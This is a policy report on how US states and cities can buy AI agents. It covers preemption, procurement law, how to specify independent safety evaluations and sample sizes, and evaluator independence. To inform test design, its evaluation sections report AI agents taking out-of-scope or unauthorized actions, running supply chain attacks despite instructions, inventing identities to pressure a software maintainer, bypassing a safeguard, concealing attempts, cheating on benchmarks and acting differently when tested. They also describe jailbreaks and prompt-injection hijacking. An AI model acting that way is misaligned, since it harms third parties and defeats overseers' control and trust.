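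The legislative framework that the White House sent Congress in March 2026 would preserve states' power over their own AI procurement, according to the reseller Carahsoft's *AI National Policy Framework*. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which favours preemption, welcomed the shift from executive action to Congress, "where it should be". In 2025 the Senate had voted 99–1 against a moratorium on state AI laws.

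The leading bill is now the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would place transparency and audit duties on frontier developers. Section 9(b) would stop states and their political subdivisions from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, third-party auditing and verification of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. That section alone could bar a state from demanding an independent evaluation, but Section 9(c)(4) preserves requirements "governing the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments". The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) confirms that the sponsors meant to keep state procurement rules and to target laws such as California's SB 53.

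Cities have less protection under this wording. The ban covers political subdivisions, which include cities and counties, but the exemption mentions procurement only by "State governments". A city could argue that section 9(c) opens by preserving the authority of political subdivisions too, or that a contract term is not imposed on a seller who accepts it freely. Either argument might fail, and Congress could remove the doubt by adding "and local" to the exemption.

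The ban would not cover much of what a city wants from a seller. The U.S. House of Representatives bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A test of whether an AI claims agent alters records without authorization concerns much smaller harms. Shutdown controls are not among the three areas the ban covers. A clause that requires the developer to report incidents is more likely to conflict with the ban, which covers reports to any governmental entity about events such as loss of control over a deployed model.

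The bill's wording may change soon. On 19 November Trahan released a new summary in which the bill would leave more protective state laws in force, an approach called floor preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not been published by 29 November, so outsiders could not check whether the procurement exemption remained or now included cities.

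The bill is also not close to becoming law. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In September its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a November hearing, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats have won both chambers of that Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026).

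If Congress passes such a law, *Crosby* becomes more relevant to shutdown controls. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a dangerous model through temporary emergency orders that the developer can contest. A state contract that let officials stop the same model for everyone, without those safeguards, would be open to the argument that it undermined the federal scheme. That argument would not apply to a contract that only let an agency stop its own use of the model.

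### One national standard or state choice

Supporters of a single standard mainly object to the cost and confusion of fifty different sets of rules. Representative Erin Houchin, a sponsor of the bill, warned against regulating "ourselves into falling behind China" (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Trahan wants developers to have "a single, clear national standard to build on" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

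Matt Schruers, who leads the technology trade group CCIA, made a more detailed case for federal preemption at a 1 December debate covered in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). He said that states might define AI products differently, and that inconsistent duties weigh most on small companies, some of which could withdraw from difficult states. CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, and Broadband Breakfast noted that the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions.

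Supporters of state choice answer that Congress has not acted and that states can try different approaches first. Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at the same debate. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government but let states keep authority over issues such as fraud and children's online safety. He said of a proposal to block certain state laws for three years, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Butler wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. In a statement quoted by MeriTalk, Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called state lawmakers "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled.

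The case for uniformity is weaker for purchasing than for regulation. A developer that dislikes Oregon's contract terms can decline the contract and keep selling to everyone else in Oregon, but it must comply with state law to sell there at all. Buyers also have different needs, so a benefits agency and a highway department should not have to run the same tests.

Some of the cost argument still applies, because small sellers might not bid if every state demanded its own evaluation of the same product. But states can avoid much of that duplication without a federal law by sharing reports, as in the earlier example of ten states.

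### Limits in purchasing law itself

A condition that federal law allows may still exceed the powers of the official who imposes it. Those powers vary by state, but a governor can generally direct how executive agencies use the discretion that statutes give them. If the law lets an agency set technical requirements for software, the governor can normally tell it to include a safety evaluation. A governor cannot override a purchasing statute, for example by telling an agency to reject the lowest qualified bidder when the law requires the agency to accept that bidder. A governor also usually cannot bind the legislature, the courts, cities or separately elected officials.

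The Supreme Court's approval of the Boston mayor's order does not change this, because the Court decided only the federal question. A governor's standard may also need public notice and comment if state law treats it as a general rule. An agency can usually avoid that process by writing the same requirement into a single solicitation, but it then has to repeat the work for each purchase.

State purchasing laws also protect competition among bidders. The American Bar Association's *Model Procurement Code*, on which many states have based their statutes, calls for specifications that encourage competition and are not unduly restrictive. Accepting reports from only one named evaluator could be unduly restrictive, particularly if that evaluator is slow, expensive or already works for one of the bidders.

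The deadline for a safety evaluation can exclude bidders. If a solicitation is open for 30 days and an evaluation takes 60, only sellers that already have a report can compete. The agency could instead require the report before the system goes into use and make payment depend on it, which would let newer companies bid without lowering the standard.

Larger contracts may also fall under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, which covers agencies in 37 US states but few, if any, city purchases. It generally applies to state contracts for goods and services worth more than about $500,000, so a typical $1 million AI contract could be covered. Covered agencies must treat suppliers from other member countries fairly and must not use technical specifications to create unnecessary obstacles to trade. Where appropriate, they should describe the performance they need rather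 than a particular design. It is therefore better to require that a supervisor be able to stop all agent actions within one minute than to require one company's control panel.

Foreign companies cannot enforce the agreement against a state in US courts, but their governments can complain. The European Union and Japan did so over the Massachusetts law on Burma before the Supreme Court struck it down.

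The EU has a more explicit version of the rule that a condition must relate to the purchase. Under *Directive 2014/24/EU*, technical specifications, award criteria and contract conditions must be linked to the subject matter of the contract. According to the directive's recitals, this excludes demands about a company's general corporate policy. An evaluation of the version a city is buying has the necessary link, but an evaluation of every model the developer makes probably does not. This is much the same result as under the footnote in *South-Central Timber*.

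The directive also allows a buyer to require a test report or certificate from a particular body, but the buyer must then accept reports from equivalent bodies. If a bidder could not obtain a report in time through no fault of its own, the buyer must consider other evidence that the product meets the requirement. That evidence can include the manufacturer's technical file, which for an AI system could consist largely of the developer's own tests. A European city that wants to keep the evaluation independent should therefore announce the requirement early enough for every bidder to obtain a report.

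## Specifying the independent safety evaluation

A solicitation that asks only for "an independent safety evaluation" lets each bidder choose the easiest one. One bidder could send a report on how the underlying model answers biology questions and another a security scan of its website, and officials would have no basis for comparing them. The agency can prevent this by stating which system the evaluator must test, which tests to use, what result counts as a pass, and how much access the evaluator gets. It first has to decide how much testing the purchase needs.

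### Sorting purchases by risk

Fully testing every AI purchase would waste money, because evaluating a cheap tool can cost many times its price. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that states review AI purchases by risk tier, following the example of San José and Colorado. An agency can do most of the sorting by asking what the system can do before a person checks its work, and whom a mistake would harm.

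Suppose the benefits agency also buys a drafting aid for letters. A clerk reads every letter before it goes out, so a bad draft wastes a few minutes. The claims agent writes directly to the case system, and a claimant may learn of a mistake only when a payment fails to arrive.

Some systems can do serious harm without taking any action themselves. An AI camera system at a Baltimore County school mistook a bag of chips for a firearm, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing AI Procurement Guardrails for Student Safety* (2026). Such a false alarm can bring the police to a student. The Federation wants high-risk systems in schools to undergo algorithmic impact assessments, which are written analyses of whom a system could harm and how.

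Three tiers are probably enough for most agencies:

| Tier | What the system does | Example | Evaluation to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Produces text that staff check before use | Drafting aid | Seller's own results and a short trial by staff |
| Medium | Flags, ranks or recommends, and staff act on the result | School weapons camera | Independent tests of accuracy, bias and security |
| High | Changes records or takes other actions without approval for each one | Benefits agent | Independent tests of dangerous capabilities, misuse, scope, accuracy, bias and security |

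The tier should depend on the system's permissions rather than on the product's name. An update that let the drafting aid send letters without a clerk would move it from the low tier to the high one.

### The model or the configured system

In the benefits agent, the seller has added written instructions, software tools, access to data, and a scaffold (the program that connects the model to its tools) to the developer's base model. A report on either the base model or the agent alone leaves questions about the other unanswered.

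A test of the base model can miss security flaws in the product built on it. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems that the agent could reach and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's team first thought that nobody could exploit the flaws, but it then combined them with an attack on the model's behaviour, and the combination worked about half the time. A test of the model alone would not have found these flaws, and an ordinary security test might have dismissed them as harmless.

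Testing only the configured system can also miss abilities of the underlying model. An evaluator who runs thousands of ordinary claims through the benefits agent won't learn whether its model can break into other computers, because no claim calls for that. The ability still matters if an attacker takes control of the agent, or if the agent looks for a way around an obstacle. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "abstraction errors" for the wrong conclusions people draw when they treat a test of one part as a test of the whole.

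A high-risk purchase needs one report on the base model and another on the agent. The agency can accept an existing report on the base model and spend its own money on testing the agent. Each report should identify the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, connected data, and the safeguards that were switched on.

### The tests and what counts as a pass

**Dangerous capabilities** are what the base model could do in the wrong hands. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill with 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level. A model gets five attempts at each, and AISI reports the average success rate. AISI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

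Longer tests use a simulated network. AISI spent five months building one, called Zero Energy, with no deliberately planted way in, and expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target part of the network in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run cost $168. However, AISI had disabled the model's safeguards, and the network had no security staff to respond. A router fault also gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

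The agency should use a high score on such a test to trigger other requirements rather than to disqualify the product, because a high score is not a defect and failing every skilled model would exclude the best ones. For example, if the model can take over a simulated network without help, the agency could require that the agent have no internet access and be able to reach only the case system.

**Resistance to misuse** depends on the safeguards. The evaluator sends requests the system should refuse, first plainly and then with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). The evaluator measures how often the system complies and how useful its answers are. For the benefits agent, the requests should include attempts by claimants and staff to get false claims approved.

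The evaluator can also record how long experts need to find a universal jailbreak, which works across many kinds of harmful request. For AISI's testers, this time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, though they still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. To pass, a system should refuse every plainly harmful request in the set and resist jailbreaking for a stated number of expert hours. This is a better criterion than "no jailbreak found", which would let an evaluator pass a system by giving up early. The required number of hours must be realistic, since a jailbreak of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took only six hours to develop, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

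**Staying within authorized scope** is the property that failed in the 2026 incidents. To test it, the evaluator gives the agent normal work with a forbidden shortcut available, such as a claim whose missing document is in a file the agent isn't allowed to open. The evaluator then counts the runs in which the agent tries the shortcut. In a comparable count across AISI's hacking tests, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an out-of-scope or prohibited action in 12.6% of runs and Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The count should come from the tools' logs rather than the agent's own account, because the models often didn't acknowledge these attempts when questioned afterwards.

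The wording of the instructions affects the result, but clear wording does not always prevent out-of-scope attacks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulation with the model's cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply chain attack on out-of-scope software, planting malicious code in software that others use, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally carried out such attacks. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

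The benefits agency should therefore ask for runs with clear instructions, runs with vague ones, and runs in which nobody answers a request for permission. The agent passes if it completes no out-of-scope action in any run. The evaluator should also report attempts that the access controls blocked, because those controls may fail.

**Accuracy and bias** tests use past claims for which experienced staff have established the right outcome. The evaluator counts serious errors, which the solicitation must define. The definition could include rejecting a valid claim, paying an invalid one and writing to the wrong person's record. The agency could set a looser limit for minor errors.

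To test for bias, the evaluator can use the paired claims described earlier, which differ only in the claimant's group, and count the pairs with different outcomes. Pairs can miss differences that arise because one group tends to submit different documents, so the evaluator should also compare how often the agent wrongly rejects real claims from each group. This second test needs a large sample. If the agent wrongly rejects about 2% of valid claims in each of two groups, and the evaluator tests 1,000 valid claims from each, the measured gap is uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points in either direction. To rule out a gap of one point, the evaluator would need about 1,500 valid claims per group, even if the measured gap were zero.

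**Security** tests of an agent focus on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. CAISI's examples include emails, websites and code repositories. A claimant could also hide instructions in an uploaded letter. The evaluator hides instructions in test claims and measures how often the agent follows them.

A fixed list of known attacks is a weak test. CAISI concluded from its experiments that evaluators should adapt their attacks to the system, look at results for each type of attack goal as well as the average, and consider repeated attempts. Repetition matters because an attack that works only 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 claims. For the benefits agent, a sensible pass mark is that no hijack changes a record or sends out personal data during a stated number of tailored attacks.

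### How many test claims are enough

Suppose the evaluator runs 300 test claims and finds no serious error. That sounds reassuring, but it is compatible with an error rate of about 1%. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no error in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

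If an evaluator finds no serious errors in 300 tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is 0.99%. At 48,000 claims a month, that rate would produce about 480 serious errors. Lowering the bound to 0.1% requires about 3,000 tests without a serious error, and about 48 serious errors a month would still be possible. If an expert needs five minutes to check each test claim, checking 3,000 takes 250 hours.

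With one error, the bound becomes roughly 4.7/*n*, so the evaluator would need about 4,740 tests with no more than one error to reach 0.1%. The agency should fix the number of tests and permitted errors in advance so that a seller can't keep testing until it gets a good result. If the agent fails and the seller corrects it, the evaluator should retest it on new claims, because success on the old ones may show only that the seller fixed those cases.

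Good products can also fail this test. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would process 3,000 claims without an error only 22% of the time. Even at 0.01%, it would fail about one time in four. An agency that finds this too strict could accept a looser bound and pay for people to review every rejection.

The formula assumes that the test claims resemble the real ones, ideally because the evaluator drew them at random from the agency's recent files. A random sample may include too few claims of rare kinds. If 2% of claimants have changed their name, a random sample of 3,000 claims contains only about 60 of theirs, and even if the system makes no errors on those 60, its error rate for that group could still be as high as about 5%. The evaluator can add several hundred more such claims and report the result separately. The formula does not work for hijacking, because an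 attacker searches for inputs that make the system fail rather than picking claims at random.

A small test can easily miss rare failures, as results for GPT-6 Astra show. OpenAI ran the model in a simulation on 54,218 tasks taken from internal use of Codex, its coding agent. The model received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In one flagged case, the model changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. At about one flag in 1,600 tasks, a test of 300 tasks would have had a 17% chance of producing at least one flag, and a test of 3,000 would have had an 85% chance.

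### What the evaluator gets to see

An evaluator can test only what the seller and the developer make available. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access to a model:

- **Black-box access** lets the evaluator send inputs and read outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. It can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot rule one out, because nobody can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. It is also unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. It is more informative if the developer also supplies a version without refusal training or safety filters, since the evaluator can then tell whether the model is unable to do something or merely refuses.
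- **Grey-box access** adds a limited view inside, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. The evaluator may also train the model further on chosen data. This can bring out abilities that prompts alone miss, and so gives a better estimate of the most the model can do.
- **White-box access** opens the model's internal calculations completely. It gives the best chance of finding hidden behaviour, including deliberate underperformance on a test. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a closed commercial model. It also carries the greatest risk of leaking the developer's secrets.

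The developer's records can cover training data, internal test results and safety measures. They help an evaluator find weak spots and check the developer's claims, but they can't establish that the developer has handed over everything. Sometimes the evaluator gets only an assurance. OpenAI, for example, gave the evaluation organization METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. A report should label such an assurance as self-certification, even when it is part of an independent evaluation.

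Access is less useful when evaluators have little time. With three weeks or less, they usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Charnock and colleagues combine these elements into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. For the benefits agency, black-box access to the finished agent is enough to test accuracy, bias and scope, provided the evaluator also gets the tools' logs. The agency could ask for AL2 in the report on the base model. Even if the developer refuses,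 the agency can require the report to include the evaluator's access level, and give more weight to reports based on deeper access.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which describe how much confidence an audit of a developer can support. They recommend AAL-1, the best of current practice, as a starting point, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible, so a solicitation that demanded either one would attract no valid bid. At AAL-2, auditors examine company-wide risks more closely than at AAL-1, so requiring it would bring a state closer to demanding an evaluation of every model a developer makes, which is legally risky.

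### Two published evaluations

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) covers a model that anyone can download from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The evaluators ran the model on their own servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check that they had set it up correctly. They then tested its capabilities, safeguards and resistance to hijacking, and compared it with other models.

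ExploitBench tests models on 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. GLM-5.2 reached 21.4% of the possible milestones in building an attack, compared with 38.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. On 285 hacking puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3%, with a standard error of 2.9 points. Its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 34% to 45%, so if the pass mark had been 40%, whether it passed would have been largely a matter of chance.

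The safeguard results depended heavily on how the evaluators made their requests. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, and public jailbreaks did little to change that. It refused none of the 10 ExploitBench tasks, which required it to build a working attack step by step. An agency that read only the first result would think the model much safer than it is. A misuse test for an agent should therefore include tasks to carry out as well as questions to answer.

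The evaluators tried to hijack GLM-5.2 using 31 public attacks with four goals, delivered through emails, calendar entries and documents. None succeeded. The evaluators also used an automated system to develop new attacks. GLM-5.2 resisted these for longer than other downloadable models, but not as long as the closed US models. Testing with the public attacks alone would not have revealed this difference.

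This report is a good example for purchasing agencies because it gives sample sizes, error margins, computing budgets and the state of the safeguards for each test. But it would not be enough to approve the benefits agent, because CAISI tested the model with a general-purpose scaffold and fictional office data. CAISI also warned that versions served over the internet might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. An agency that downloaded the model would face another problem, because anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards.

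The second evaluation is useful for writing test conditions because it went wrong. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the real internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

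Nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%) involved such actions. The other five models had none, but they had only 44 runs between them, about nine each. By the formula above, no failures in nine runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%, so this does not show that any of the five was safer than Mythos 5. The Mythos 5 figure is also uncertain because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

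Mistakes in the test contributed. In a number of runs, an incorrect prompt led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the permitted scope. The prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems out of scope but, as OpenAI noted in its account, did not explain how agents were allowed to use the internet. AISI had deliberately left internet access open, and its general security monitoring raised the alarm only after data had left the system. However, some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed to solve the task properly.

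A test of the benefits agent could do similar damage if it ran against the live case system. The solicitation should require the evaluator to use a copy of the records, block outside connections that the test doesn't need, and watch the runs as they happen.

### What weakens a result

The most common weakness in evaluations is too little effort to draw out what a model can do. AISI found that raising the limit on computing effort changed how capable agents appeared. Help Net Security reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. The limit of 50 million that AISI had used for its harder hacking puzzles would have stopped that run before it succeeded. Small set-up details also affect scores. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a prompt that Z.ai recommended. A low score on dangerous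 capabilities is convincing only if the report shows that the evaluator tried hard, so the agency should require the report to state the computing limit, the number of attempts and the tools the model had.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. AISI called this the main limitation of its Astra results, and OpenAI acknowledged it for its own alignment tests of the same model. An agent might be more careful because it has detected a test, or more reckless because it believes the targets are fictional. Hiding a test is difficult. AISI once placed an agent in an isolated test environment, and the agent worked out the institute's name and a staff member's identity despite AISI's precautions.

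A purchasing agency has an advantage over most evaluators because it can test the agent on real work. The agent can process incoming claims alongside staff for a month, using a copy of the case system that accepts its changes without affecting anyone. Because the claims are real and the system responds normally, the agent has few clues that it is in a test. The agency would first need to settle the evaluator's access to personal data.

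Flawed benchmarks are a third problem. A benchmark is a standard set of test tasks, and a public one may be in a model's training data. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that CAISI had written. Agents with internet access can also look up the answers. CAISI caught OpenAI's GPT-5 doing so three times on a public set of 40 hacking tasks. CAISI advises evaluators to read the records of test runs for signs of cheating, close loopholes in the tasks and state the rules clearly. The agency should ask for at least some private test tasks and should not give the seller the agency's own test claims in advance.

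Finally, a report describes only one version of a system. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and propose that each finding state the conditions under which it stops being valid. According to The Decoder, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards several times after AISI's testers broke them, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Moving to a newer model can change much more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the score on the easy tasks in one hacking test rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with Astra. The evaluator should therefore list the changes that would invalidate the report, such as a new model, a new tool or wider permissions, so that the contract can require retesting after any of them.

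## Choosing an evaluator and keeping it independent

An evaluator can be a separate company with no product to sell and still have reasons to go easy on a seller. It needs the developer's cooperation to get access to the model, and it may want the same customer next year. The strength of those reasons depends largely on who picks the evaluator and who pays it. A purchasing agency has four options:

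| Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the full report | Main pressure on the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller | The seller, which can add the cost to its bid | The seller, and the agency if the contract requires it | To please the seller and win repeat work |
| The agency | The agency | The agency, which decides what to pass on | To please officials who want the project to go ahead |
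| A state office, from a pool | Sellers or agencies, through a fee that the office sets | The state office and the agency | To stay in the pool, with little reason to please any one seller |
| An earlier buyer, whose report the agency reuses | The earlier buyer or its seller | Anyone the first contract allows | Whatever pressure applied to the first evaluation |

Letting the seller choose the evaluator takes the least effort, but the seller can then commission several evaluations and submit only the most favorable. Suppose the benefits agent makes a serious error on 0.1% of claims. It then has a 5% chance of making no serious errors in the 3,000-claim test described earlier. If the seller quietly paid five evaluators to run the test on separate samples, it would have a 23% chance of getting at least one report with no serious errors. The solicitation can prevent this by requiring the seller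 to name its evaluator before testing starts and to disclose every outside evaluation of the same version.

When the agency commissions the evaluation, the seller can't suppress a bad report. But officials who chose the benefits agent and announced a launch date may not welcome a finding that delays the launch, so the evaluator should report to an office that doesn't run the project, such as the agency's internal auditor. The agency also has to find the money for the evaluation, which could cost a fifth of the price of a typical contract.

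Having a state office assign evaluators removes most of the seller's influence over the choice, provided sellers can't reject evaluators they dislike. The office needs a fairly large pool for this to work. If the pool has only five evaluators and three have a conflict of interest with the developer, the seller knows it will get one of the other two.

Reusing a report is the cheapest option, but the first buyer may have promised to keep it confidential. This problem is hard to solve once the contract is signed, but the buyer can easily prevent it by including a clause that lets other governments read the report under the same duty of confidentiality. The clause costs the first buyer almost nothing.

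### What changed when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on these choices comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat, where the regulator requires certain industrial plants to commission regular pollution audits. Plants normally choose and pay the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, covering 473 plants.

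About half of the plants stayed under the usual system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the researchers' measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the limit, and the plants responded by polluting less. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors.

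Gujarat had already certified its auditors and limited how many plants each could audit in a year. Those rules did not stop auditors from reporting what their customers wanted. A government that licenses AI evaluators but still lets sellers choose them could get a similar result.

The experiment changed assignment, payment and checking together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. A lenient evaluator also has more discretion when testing an AI system than when measuring smokestack emissions. It doesn't have to falsify results if it can choose easy tests, which is another reason for the agency to specify the tests in the solicitation.

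Rechecking a random sample of the evaluator's work would take fairly little time. Suppose the evaluator checks 3,000 test claims and leaves 30 serious errors out of its report. A second team that rechecks 150 of those claims at random has a 79% chance of finding at least one of the omitted errors. At five minutes a claim, this takes 12.5 hours. The evaluator would have to keep the inputs, outputs and tool logs for every test, and it should know from the start that somebody will recheck a sample.

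### Pressure from access and free computing

An evaluator may need a developer's goodwill even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Rif Saurous, who works for the evaluation organization METR, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs", CalMatters reported. He said this was because auditors want the labs to keep working with them. This is one person's testimony and doesn't show that METR has ever softened a finding, but it is fairly credible because METR has nothing obvious to gain from admitting to this pressure.

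Computing can create the same dependence. METR investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the inquiry used about $400,000 in credits for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI gave METR for free. That is twice the assumed price of the entire evaluation of the benefits agent. For the inquiry, METR also used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack, so that model could have missed or excused the same behaviour.

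An evaluator that couldn't afford its own computing would have to accept the developer's offer of free computing or do a much smaller investigation. A purchasing agency can reduce this problem by treating free computing as a form of payment. The evaluator would disclose the amount, and the developer would commit to it before testing begins, with no right to withdraw it over an unwelcome result. The agency could also pay for the computing.

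### California's two laws on evaluators

SB 813 and AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, are California's first laws on who may evaluate AI. Neither has yet produced a list of evaluators that agencies can choose from.

SB 813 creates a state designation for independent verification organizations, which are bodies with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements and the rules for granting, suspending and ending a designation. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Grounds for suspension include misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses.

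The criteria allow the company under assessment to pay the evaluator reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. This rules out the crudest form of influence, a bonus for a pass, but an evaluator could still be lenient in the hope of being hired again.

The law also doesn't require any company to hire one of these organizations in order to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. A release from the bill's author, published by the California Senate, calls the framework voluntary. That provision doesn't stop a state agency from requiring such an evaluation when it buys a system, so a purchasing condition could give the designation its first practical use.

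Earlier versions of the bill gave companies a stronger incentive to seek certification. If a certified system caused harm, the developer would have had a defence in court, or at least a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. That would have created demand for evaluations, but it would also have rewarded developers for finding the most lenient evaluator. Under the final version, a court may consider an audit as evidence but need not treat it as decisive.

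AB 1405 covers AI auditors more broadly, creating a public registry and setting rules for their conduct, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not audit its own work or have an interest in the company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. It may not assign anyone who, within the previous 12 months, held a position of responsibility at the company related to the subject of the audit. Nobody working on an audit may negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

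An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for 12 months after the audit. The final law lacks that ban, so an evaluator could apply for a job with the developer soon after signing a favourable report. An agency can add the 12-month ban to its own contract with the evaluator, if state employment law allows it. Licensed accountants may follow their own professional standards instead of the independence rules.

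Registration is weak evidence of skill. To register, an auditor pays a fee and describes its services, its certifications, the laws it audits against, its methods, and the basis for any claims about the accuracy of those methods. The law doesn't require the state to check any of this before issuing a registration number. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal.

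The rules on reports are more useful to a buyer. An auditor must describe the limits of its work, including any gaps in the evidence or access it received, and keep the supporting records for ten years. It is required to give the report only to the company it audited, so an agency that wants to read it has to secure that right in the purchase contract.

Many of the tests an agency needs may also fall outside AB 1405. The law covers audits of internal controls, processes or systems that are necessary for compliance with state law. It might not cover a test that a contract requires, such as one checking whether the benefits agent opens forbidden files. The solicitation should therefore apply the independence rules directly instead of asking only for "a registered AI auditor".

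### When the lists will exist

SB 813 gave the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its requirements, procedures and criteria for designating evaluators, and Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 moved the deadline to 1 May 2027. The statute did not require evaluators to be certified by the original deadline, although Stan described it that way. Once the criteria are published, organizations still have to apply and the agency has to review their applications. Neither the law nor the order sets a date for the first designation, so purchasing agencies will probably have no approved evaluators to choose from on 1 May 2027.

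AB 1405 required a registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. The State of California later issued an order moving that deadline to 1 December 2027 and directing the Government Operations Agency to begin issuing registration numbers and publishing auditors' details then. The order did not change the start date of the ban on unregistered auditors performing the audits the law covers, which is still 1 January 2029. The registry should therefore exist for 13 months while unregistered auditors can still compete for the same work.

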